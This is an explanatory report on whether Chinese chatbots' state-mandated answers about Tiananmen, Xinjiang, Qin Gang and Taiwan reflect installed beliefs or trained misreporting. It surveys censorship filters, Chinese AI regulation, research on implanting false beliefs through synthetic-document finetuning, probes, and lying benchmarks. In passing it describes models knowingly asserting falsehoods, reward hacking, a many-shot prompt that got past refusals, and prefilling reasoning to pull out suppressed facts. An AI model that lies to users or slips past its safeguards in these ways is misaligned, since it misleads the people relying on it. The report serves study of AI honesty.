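# Whether politically mandated chatbot answers are sincere beliefs or trained misreporting

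## What the disputed answers are and where they come from

A mandated answer is a chatbot answer shaped by a legal or political requirement to follow a state's position. Most documented cases come from China, where companies that offer chatbots to the public must keep their output in line with official positions. The best-known subjects are the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the mass detention of Uyghurs in the Xinjiang region, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the status of Taiwan. Some mandated answers contradict well-documented facts, yet the same model may give those facts when a user asks in another language or rewords the question. It is therefore unclear whether the model believes the official claim, produces it while representing something else as true, or does neither.

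Qin Gang became China's foreign minister at the end of 2022 and lost the post seven months later. In March 2025 researchers asked Qwen, the chatbot of the e-commerce company Alibaba, five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin was dismissed. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues report in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that four of the answers treated the dismissal as a fact and mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair. The other denied any dismissal and described a "normal cadre rotation exchange".

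Qwen's four matching answers are factual answers because they give information that the official position leaves out or denies. They can still contain errors. The one that Ablove and colleagues print attributes the phrase "lifestyle issues" to the official announcement of July 2023, which gave no reason. The remaining answer is a state narrative, which asserts the official position as fact. Chatbots have refused other questions, as when Kimi, the chatbot of the startup Moonshot AI, replied only "I can't answer this question" in Chinese. A deflection changes the subject without saying that it declines to answer. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked the chatbot DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. Both times, DeepSeek gave nearly the same text about China's independent judiciary and the dangers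 of disinformation, without mentioning Zhang's name.

These kinds overlap. A state narrative can consist mostly of true sentences. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Alibaba's later model Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The answer was entirely positive, citing renewable energy, infrastructure lending and the fall in poverty, and described the country as "increasingly viewed positively". Polling by the Pew Research Center in 2025 found views of China broadly negative but improving, so that phrase is nearly defensible on its own. The answer misleads through its selection of facts, which a test that checks only for false sentences would not detect.

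### How a chatbot is made, and where a mandate can enter

Developers first train a neural network, called a base model, on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with ten more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

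Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example requests with suitable replies, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, to push it towards the replies they prefer. The same process that teaches a model to decline a request for bomb instructions can teach it to decline a question about a political leader. Developers also put every conversation into a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. The model then writes what comes after the assistant's marker, so a chatbot's answer is still a continuation of text, now written as a particular character's words.

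A company puts the model inside an online service before the public uses it. The service may add hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, supply web search results, and run filters, which are separate programs that scan the question or the answer and block what they match.

A mandate can enter at each of these points. It can decide which documents go into the training text, and a model that has read mostly official accounts of an event may simply have learned them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. In post-training, the mandate can shape the example replies and the scores. In the service, it can be an instruction,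 a choice of search sources or a filter.

Whether a model believes a politically mandated answer depends partly on the stage at which the mandate is applied. A filter that hides an answer leaves the model unchanged, so it is no evidence that the model believes the official line. Selecting the training text could in principle change what the model represents as true. Post-training is the hard case because it could change what the model represents as true, or only what it says as an assistant.

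### Filters and weights

Ablove and colleagues distinguished the effects of filters from those of the models by examining network traffic. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked five services each of the 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. For every question they recorded the text on the screen and decrypted what the server had sent to the browser. Blocking leaves traces in that traffic, such as an error code or a long answer that never reaches the screen.

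| Service (company) | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Where most of the blocking happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | on the answer (79%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | on the answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | on the answer (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | on the question (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | on the question (89%) |

Input filters at four of the five services (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", asked in Chinese, before it reached the model. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a code for 4 June that Chinese internet users invented to get around keyword lists. The filters blocked the same questions in all five runs, as one would expect of software that matches words.

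Output filters were less consistent because they act on whatever the model happens to write. Across the services, the researchers counted 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, and it blocked only 29 of those every time. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote that Xi Jinping is the leader and added a sentence on his position in the Party. The server sent that text to the browser, but the screen showed a content warning instead. Reporters Without Borders saw the same thing happen live in DeepSeek, where a list of Chinese Nobel laureates vanished as the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the 2010 peace prize, began to appear. In both cases the model produced the fact, and the censorship happened afterwards.

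Users cannot reliably tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. DeepSeek blocked inputs without warning, and Doubao's output filter replaced the answer with an apology that looked like any other message. Only the network traffic distinguished these from refusals the model had written.

Ablove and colleagues found 57 such refusals, which were short, identical word for word, and generated in full by the models. One was DeepSeek's reply to a question about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a famine. On average, the refusals appeared in only three of five runs. The state narrative about Qin Gang also came from the model rather than a filter, so the dispute over belief is really about that answer and others like it.

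But the evidence on this point is thin. Ablove and colleagues designed the study to measure filters and call their observations about the models anecdotal. They also left web search on, and Qwen searched in 98% of the cases that got past its input filter. Qwen's four factual answers about Qin Gang may therefore come from pages it had just retrieved, in which case they are weak evidence of what its weights contain.

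Running DeepSeek's weights outside its own service removes the app's filters, but it does not remove the official line. The technology writer Kevin Xu ran the company's V3 model on a local computer and found that it would discuss Tiananmen. The China Media Project then tried the R1 model in the official app, on another company's servers, and in locally run versions that their publishers advertised as "uncensored". The local versions were smaller models, so the comparison is rough. Even so, when asked in Chinese about Taiwanese identity, on which Taiwanese institutions poll regularly, the "uncensored" model gave no figure and stated that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". In English, the same model gave a figure and then cast doubt on it.

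### What the law requires

China's central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. They forbid content that damages the country's image or incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. They also require providers to make output more accurate. In the China Media Project's tests, DeepSeek's models treated official statistics as the accurate ones.

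Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file them with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on filings for September and October, reports a total of 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps or functions that run on an already filed model had registered with local offices.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out in detail what a model must do. Its English translation (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) lists 31 risks, ranging from trade-secret leaks to incitement of separatism and harm to the "national image". Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

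The standard reaches into each stage of a model's making:

- A developer may not collect text from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter all training data before use.
- During training, the safety of the output must be one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions and further training the model on replies that human reviewers have approved.
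- At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Testers draw no fewer than 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which the developer should refresh monthly.

A note in the standard defines the content under test as the model's original output, before any other processing. A company whose model talks freely about forbidden subjects therefore has to change the model to pass, rather than put a strict filter over it. The 10% allowance helps explain why services also keep filters, since one bad answer in ten is too many for a company that may have to account for each of them.

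The standard also tests refusals. Under the reference methods at the back, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of another set, which must include questions on China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every delicate question would therefore fail. Its answers also must not harm the national image or count as "false and harmful information". The standard does not prescribe wording about 1989 or any other event, but a developer who trains against both tests has a good reason to teach the model to give an acceptable version of events rather than refuse, and that is much closer to an assertion. It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these requirements. The translation's editors doubt that the more demanding measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

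China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), its new article on AI promises state support for research and infrastructure. The law also raises the maximum fine for ordinary network operators from 100,000 to 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave. These fines are for cybersecurity failures, such as a large data leak, so they are only indirectly relevant to chatbot answers.

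Interim measures on human-like AI services dealt more directly with the content of answers. Five government agencies issued them, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They ban "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its past that contradict or belittle the official one, and require training data to conform to the core socialist values. They cover companions and virtual partners but expressly exclude question-answering services and work assistants, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An ordinary chatbot asked about 1989 still falls under the 2023 measures.

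Enforcement also reached the general chatbots. In September the regulator reported that Doubao, Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training and output content, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. That campaign mostly targeted impersonation, false information and sexual material. China still had no single national AI law on 4 November, when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up work on one.

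Other countries have narrower requirements that touch on chatbot answers. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It does not govern what a company's chatbot tells the public. In March 2024 India's information technology ministry told platforms to seek permission before releasing under-tested AI models and to keep their AI from threatening the electoral process, but it dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Russia has punished "knowingly false information" about its armed forces since March 2022. That law covers anyone who publishes and does not specifically mention chatbots, but it gives a Russian chatbot company an obvious reason to avoid the war in Ukraine. None of these rules sets a pass mark for a model's answers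 on national history.

### Historical facts, disputed numbers and political status

The words "false" and "believes" fit some mandated answers better than others. Some of the disputed claims are plain historical facts. Soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989 and the following morning, so an answer that denies it is false. Qin Gang's dismissal is also a historical fact. A model that denies it has a false belief if it treats the denial as true, but is misstating what it knows if it represents the dismissal as real.

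The death toll of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is disputed. The Chinese government spoke at the time of 200 to 300 dead, including soldiers, while a British diplomatic cable made public in 2017 gave a minimum of 10,000 civilians. There is no settled figure to check a model's answer against. A model could still mislead by presenting the official number as the only one, or by leaving it out. R1's answer about the schoolchildren who died in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake gave no number, although its reasoning mentioned an official total of about 5,000 and the dispute over it. To call such an answer insincere, one would have to show that the model's own estimate or uncertainty differs from what it wrote.

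The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan but has never governed it, and governments word their positions on the claim differently. "Taiwan is part of China" can express a legal view or a loyalty, and evidence does not settle it in the way that it settles whether troops opened fire. A model that repeats the sentence might be doing something like what a diplomat does when reading out a government's position. The longer formula adds "since ancient times", a historical claim that evidence can test, and the Qing empire annexed the island only in the 1680s.

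A single topic can involve facts, estimates and judgements. In Xinjiang, it is a fact that the Chinese state ran mass detention camps, the number of people it held is an estimate, and whether the policy amounts to genocide is a legal judgement. Qwen's answer to Reporters Without Borders dismissed reports of "concentration camps" as "baseless speculation" and described training centres instead, which mixed a denial of fact with an argument over a label. Experiments on lying are easier to interpret when they use questions of plain fact than when they use questions about Taiwan.

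### Four accounts of a mandated answer

In this report, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says, infers and does. To assert a claim is to present it as true while speaking for oneself. An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes it. A lie is an assertion the speaker believes to be false. Most definitions also require an intention to deceive, though philosophers dispute that condition.

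Whether a language model can have any of these states is itself open to argument, and each account answers in its own way. Applied to Qwen's claim that Qin Gang had merely rotated out of his post, they run as follows:

- Installed belief: training has made the model treat the false claim as true in all the ways it treats other claims as true, so the answer is sincere and mistaken.
- Knowing misstatement: the model represents the dismissal as real and asserts the opposite, whether or not it has any intention to deceive.
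- Script or refusal: the model reproduces a form of words that training has attached to this sort of question, and in doing so asserts nothing, much as a recorded announcement does not.
- Belief that varies with context: the model believes in the rotation under some conditions and in the dismissal under others, so both answers can be sincere even though they contradict each other.

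## The view that the model believes what it says

According to the installed-belief account, a mandated answer is an honest mistake. A pupil who learns a false version of history at school and repeats it in an exam is sincere, even if the officials who wrote the textbook knew better. The pupil still believes it, whatever the officials' motive for teaching it. The same would apply to a chatbot that treats an official claim as true because its developer had to satisfy a regulator.

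This argument relies on dispositionalism, the view that believing something means having suitable tendencies, such as to assert it, draw conclusions from it and act on it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an essay on whether AI systems can have welfare, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a claim means tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. That definition requires neither a brain nor conscious experience. The essay argues that agents built on language models can have beliefs on almost every theory it considers.

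A model that believed the army killed no one in Beijing in June 1989 would deny the killings when a user asked about them, but it would also have to reason as if they had not happened. If a user asked it to estimate how many emergency patients the city's hospitals took in on the night of 3 June, it would start from the figure for an ordinary Saturday.

Belief in this sense is a useful concept only if it predicts what a model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying belief state could explain a model's different outputs, and found that it predicted the behaviour of highly capable models well but not necessarily that of early ones. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that models have beliefs, but a dispositionalist holds that having a belief is nothing more than being disposed to behave in such ways.

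Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer critics who say that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They argue that the goal of a training process does not settle how the trained system reaches it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people who track the truth about many things. The same argument applies to political training. A company may want only answers that pass inspection, and a model could meet that goal by coming to treat the official account as true. It could also meet it in other ways, so the argument allows for the installed-belief account but does not show that it is right.

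### Four standards for a belief

An experimenter can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect the winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, as well as its behaviour. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in generating text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

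They propose four standards for such a tag, each a matter of degree. Take the sentence "no one died in the square". On a narrow reading accounts differ, since most of the killing took place on the avenues leading to Tiananmen Square. On the broad reading, that the army killed no civilians in Beijing that night, it is false. A model that believed the broad claim would have to meet the standards as follows:

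- Accuracy: the tag must usually be right on settled questions that the model should have learned, such as the capitals of countries. The standard leaves room for false beliefs elsewhere. Once the tag has proved reliable on ordinary facts, it must mark "no one died in the square" as true.
- Coherence: the tag must survive paraphrase and simple logic. It must mark "soldiers killed civilians in Beijing that night" as false, and it must give the same verdict on the original sentence when someone joins it to "and Paris is in France".
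- Uniformity: the tag must be the same one across subjects. If the model kept a separate tag for politics that tracked what officials approve, that tag would represent approval, and it would not show that the model believed the sentence.
- Use: the model must draw on the tag when it writes. If researchers edited the activations to flip the tag from true to false, the model should stop denying the deaths, and its estimate of hospital admissions should rise.

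These standards are hard to apply to a political denial. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an early probe that scored over 80% on plain factual sentences, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". A probe of that kind would be close to useless on "No one died in the square", which is a negative sentence. A probe can also learn the wrong property. Most sources usually state the truth on uncontroversial questions, so a probe trained only on such questions may track what most sources state instead of what is true. The two can differ when the question involves a state narrative, especially in a model trained on a lot of official text.

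### Installing a false belief on purpose

Researchers have shown that training can install some false beliefs, at least by the dispositionalist's test. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model lists the kinds of document that would mention the claim in that world, such as news reports and textbooks, then writes and revises them. The researchers then fine-tune (further train) another model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. None of the documents shows a chatbot answering a question.

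Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adopted a wide range of false claims in this way, though not the most implausible ones. After training on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance, it used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers described both laws and asked which was more likely, it chose the real inverse-square law.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deep such beliefs go. They installed 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time, and mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training data so that the model would not bring up the claim everywhere. For comparison, they put the claim in the model's instructions or edited the weights directly. They measured depth in three ways.

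Generality measures whether a model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. Models given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The document-trained models and those with the claim in their instructions usually reasoned from it, while the models with edited weights did not.

Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, though 59% had rejected it. In the printed examples, the document-trained model defended the claim, citing high turnout in rural counties, while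 a model with the claim only in its instructions went back to the real result. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The test of internal representation is whether the model represents the claim the way it represents facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the installed claims. If the probe can still pick out a falsehood, the model may represent it as false even while asserting it. The probe mostly classed the installed claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it also classed claims as true in models that had been given them in their instructions, and those models dropped the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

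They therefore ran a stricter test. They installed 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes specifically to separate the two, checking each probe on a claim it had not seen. The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Survived scrutiny | Stricter probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | usually | missed all of them |
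| Event before the data ends | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | usually | missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually | detected |
| Flat contradiction of basic knowledge | gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | detected |

A model may still believe a claim that a probe detects as implanted. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

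Wang and colleagues also taught Haiku false instructions for dangerous tasks, such as a recipe for a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice and baking soda. When they got past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance, the model almost always gave the false version. If a mandated answer is an installed belief, getting past a refusal should likewise produce the official claim.

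### What the 2026 follow-ups add

Later experiments suggest that models can hold installed beliefs, but that these beliefs can be patchy. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its instructions. They measured how often it acted on a claim it had not been trained on while not citing the instructions as its source. The rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000. These beliefs gave way to a sceptical user more easily than beliefs instilled by documents about a single claim.

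Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words, to count words such as "false" and "mistaken". In models trained on documents about one false claim, these words rarely appeared for that claim but did appear for other falsehoods. If a model mistakenly but sincerely believes the official claim about 1989, it should show the same pattern. Sutradhar and Roger warn that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, because developers can train a model to say that it believes something. This warning applies to companies that train models to pass a content test.

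Two other papers found gaps between what a model says and what guides its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models sometimes recalled installed knowledge accurately when asked directly but did not apply it in later tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) favourably. The model then praised reward hacking even under hostile questioning. But when they trained it to reward-hack, its misbehaviour spread further into other areas, although documents presenting reward hacking as harmless should have limited the spread. Its stated opinion had changed more than whatever governed its later learning.

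Training a claim into a model can also change its other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a 3-billion-weight model that updated related beliefs to fit a falsehood but also shifted unrelated ones. An 8-billion-weight model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always update related ones.

### Why approved answers are a different kind of training

Training on approved replies, which China's national standard suggests, differs from training on synthetic documents in ways that matter for belief. The model sees questions and answers in the assistant's voice, and developers normally train it to predict only the replies. The examples cluster around questions a censor would think to ask, and are unlikely to include hospital records or travel guides that take the official account of 1989 for granted.

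Some of Slocum and colleagues' variations come close to this kind of training. When they replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well but used it much less in other reasoning. When they replaced the documents with conversations, training on both sides worked as well as the documents had, but training on only the assistant's replies implanted the claim less firmly. So approved answers could install a belief if they were numerous and varied enough, but the usual training is better at producing the assertion than the inferences that should follow from it.

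In a further variation, closer to the idea of a script, the researchers trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction listing certain claims as false and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer made those claims. The researchers' explanation is that training had changed a role the model could play and left its ordinary truth-telling alone. Merely labelling documents as false did not stop the model from absorbing the plausible claims. Ordinary post-training contains no explicit order to pretend, but a model might learn to treat sensitive questions as a cue to play a role. The experiment does not show whether that happens.

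How probable a model found a false claim beforehand was also a good predictor of whether the claim took hold. A model that has read many accounts of June 1989 should initially find a denial very unlikely, so the denial is more like the cubic gravity claim than the golfer claim. Qin Gang's supposed rotation to another post is more like the golfer claim, because officials do change jobs and the event was recent. An honest error is therefore more plausible there. It is even more plausible for a model whose training data ended before his dismissal in July 2023, because the model would have no knowledge of the dismissal to overwrite.

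Choosing what goes into the original training text could instill beliefs more effectively, because official news reports resemble synthetic documents far more than approved replies do.

### Answers that change with the wording

The main objection to the installed-belief account is that a belief should not vanish when someone rewords the question, since rewording changes nothing in the world the belief is about. A model that denies an event in Chinese but describes it in English fails the coherence standard on the disputed claim. Beliefs installed with synthetic documents are more consistent. Slocum and colleagues trained models only on English documents, then asked about the false claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models agreed with the claims as often as they had in English. Adding as many as ten distracting clauses to a question made no difference either.

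Defenders can reply that human beliefs also vary in stability. People who are sure of a date may waver when a friend asks whether they are certain, and psychologists have long documented inconsistencies in people's judgements. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates Wang and colleagues' work, goes further and suggests that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. On that view, an official claim that a model asserts but applies only occasionally is a weak belief.

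Models can give up even firm knowledge under some kinds of pressure. Slocum and colleagues gave an unmodified Llama model a web search result supporting a false claim. For most kinds of fact, it accepted the claim about as often as the document-trained models gave up the false claims they had been trained on when shown the true account. Qwen's factual answers about Qin Gang may have drawn on search results, so they are compatible with an earlier false belief.

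This reply can explain answers that vary at random or change in response to new evidence, but switching languages doesn't give the model new evidence, and the resulting differences aren't random. If the model held a weak belief, its answers should waver in both Chinese and English. If they reliably differ between the two languages, a defender of the installed-belief account has to say that the model believes one thing in Chinese and another in English, which means adopting the account on which belief varies with context.

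## The view that the model knowingly says what is false

According to the view that models knowingly say what is false, a model that denies an event in Chinese and describes it in English has a single belief about what happened. It has been trained to contradict that belief in some settings, and a question about 1989 is more likely to trigger the trained answer in Chinese than in English.

The best evidence for this account is that models sometimes give the facts on subjects where they usually give false answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions. It replied that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting and promoting them. Most of its answers about the Uyghurs were false, but a few contained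 the facts, and the researchers concluded that such models "possess knowledge they are trained to suppress". In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 claimed ignorance about Tiananmen but described the crackdown when they wrote the first words of its reasoning. They concluded that there was "a wide gulf between what an AI says, and what an AI knows".

Developers also have more reason to change what a model says than what it believes. China's content test grades a model's answers, so a company whose model has already learned the facts can pass by changing only those answers. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with improbable claims suggest that changing the belief would be harder.

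It is unclear how common the pattern is. Casademunt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored topics, asked Qwen3-32B each one five times, and kept the 100 that it answered least accurately. They favored questions that drew both true and false answers over those that the model always refused. The mixture of true and false answers is good evidence that Qwen has some of the facts, but the proportions would probably differ in an ordinary sample of sensitive questions.

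### Lying without trying to deceive

A false answer from a model that has the facts is not automatically a lie. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes to be untrue. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. An answer that misleads by selecting true facts, as Qwen3's account of China's international reputation mostly did, is not a lie on this definition.

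If lying requires an intention to deceive, a mandated answer may not be a lie, because a model trained to give approved replies may have no aim concerning what the user believes. But many philosophers now reject that condition. Thomas Carson gives the example of a guilty student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student does not expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. Roy Sorensen calls statements of this kind bald-faced lies, and he defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe".

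On Sorensen's definition, a model can lie without intending to deceive the user, as long as it asserts something. He counts a statement as an assertion if someone with no other information might believe it. A doctor in an Iraqi hospital during the war meets this test when he tells a journalist that he sees no uniforms, even though the journalist can see patients wearing them. Qwen's reply about Uyghur traditions meets it more easily, since many readers have no other information.

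Statements under duress are harder to classify. In Michael Dummett's example, persecutors force a Christian to say something blasphemous, and everyone present knows that he does not believe it. Kenyon (2010), in *Assertion and capitulation*, argues that coercion turns such seeming assertions into capitulations. An audience that knows about the coercion should not hold the speaker to his words, any more than it would hold an actor to his lines. Sorensen objects that victims would not resist so desperately if the words asserted nothing, and Kenyon replies that pride and dignity explain the resistance. Sorensen also counts the praise that citizens of a dictatorship must repeat to one another as lying, while Jennifer Saul finds it unclear whether the speakers vouch for what they say.

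Kenyon's view is most persuasive where everyone recognises the duress. A user in Beijing may well recognise an official formula about Xinjiang, but a foreign pupil writing an essay may not. In *Coercion and Lies*, Hawley (2017) argues that coerced speakers do not lie, even when their audience is unaware of the coercion. To assert something is to make oneself answerable for its truth, and she holds that coercion removes the power to do this, much as a promise made under threat typically does not bind. Coerced speakers may still be wrong to mislead an innocent listener.

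If this reasoning applied to chatbots, no mandated answer would be a lie, even when the model represented the claim as false. But the comparison is loose, because the law threatens the company, and nobody is threatening the model when a user asks it a question. Hawley distinguishes threats, which leave the speaker to choose between bad options, from coercion that overwhelms the will, as hypnosis might. A model that reasoned about a rule, expected a penalty and complied would resemble the threatened speaker, while one that simply produced the approved sentence would be closer to the hypnotised speaker. Unlike the threatened speaker, the hypnotised speaker does not speak intentionally and need not have the truth in mind.

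### Comparing an answer with a belief

Experimenters need a definition that they can apply to thousands of answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, keep the intention to deceive in their definition of lying but do not test for it. Instead they write situations in which a false answer would plausibly deceive someone. Each of about 1,500 examples concerns a claim that they can check, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

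1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for instance in a press statement. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the situations include defending a falsehood that the model has already told and continuing a draft that contains one.
2. The researchers ask about the claim neutrally three times. If it has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, B.
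3. They compare B with the statement made under pressure, S. If S differs from B, the model has lied. Evasions go into a separate category, as do cases where the neutral answers conflict and the model therefore has no settled belief.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, lied on 63% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

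The procedure works badly for mandated answers because it assumes that the pressure comes from the prompt. Suppose a researcher used it in Chinese on the claim that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989. The developer has trained the model to answer the neutral question with the official account or a refusal. If the model denies the killings every time, the procedure records the denial as its belief and counts the model as honest but inaccurate. If the model refuses, or if its answers to the indirect questions contradict the denial, the procedure records no belief and so cannot count the model as lying. The benchmark also excludes omissions and matters of opinion, so it does not cover claims about the status of Taiwan.

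*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) has the same difficulty. It defines the probability of hallucination, or unintended error, as 1 − P(truth), where P(truth) is the chance of a true answer to a plain question. It defines the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the chance of an untrue answer when the model has an instruction or incentive to answer falsely. A false denial in response to a plain question therefore counts as a hallucination, even if the model represents the denied claim as true. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception without pressure in the prompt. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so applying it to a mandated answer would require establishing both the model's intention and its belief.

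### One answer and three criteria

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intention out. They study knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes although it believes them to be false. In their notation, a reply to a context C contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement s for which Bel_M(¬s | C) holds. This means that the model M, given that context, believes that s is false. They accept any one of three criteria as enough to establish a belief:

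- Contextual evidence: the conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a search result that states it.
- Neutral elicitation: the conversation contains some pressure to deny the claim, and the model affirms it with high probability once the researcher removes that pressure and changes nothing else.
- Training-instilled belief: the model is good at predicting a body of training text that it could not predict well without having internalised the claim as true.

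Suppose Qwen praised the government's protection of Uyghur traditions and then denied that schools in Xinjiang had restricted the use of the Uyghur language. Whether the denial is a knowing falsehood depends on whether Qwen believes the schools did restrict it.

When the user asks a bare question, contextual evidence cannot show whether the model knows its answer is false, because the conversation contains nothing else. If Qwen had first searched the web and found a report of the restrictions, the denial would count as a knowing falsehood. So would its claim that Qin Gang had merely changed posts, if it had just retrieved reports of his dismissal. But this criterion assumes that the model accepts what it retrieves. A person who reads a foreign news report, takes it for propaganda and denies what it describes is not lying.

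Neutral elicitation requires that researchers can remove the pressure on a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues could do this easily with multiple-choice exam questions. On a question about the Stone Age, Qwen3.5-397B chose option C in all ten attempts. When they added a line marking D as correct in the answer key, it argued for D in some attempts, and deleting that line restores neutral conditions. The question about Uyghur schools has no such line to delete, because the pressure comes from the model's weights and the subject triggers it. Qwen usually gives the official answer to the plain question. If that question counts as neutral, as it would for Ren and colleagues, then Qwen believes that the schools have not restricted the language, and its denial is sincere.

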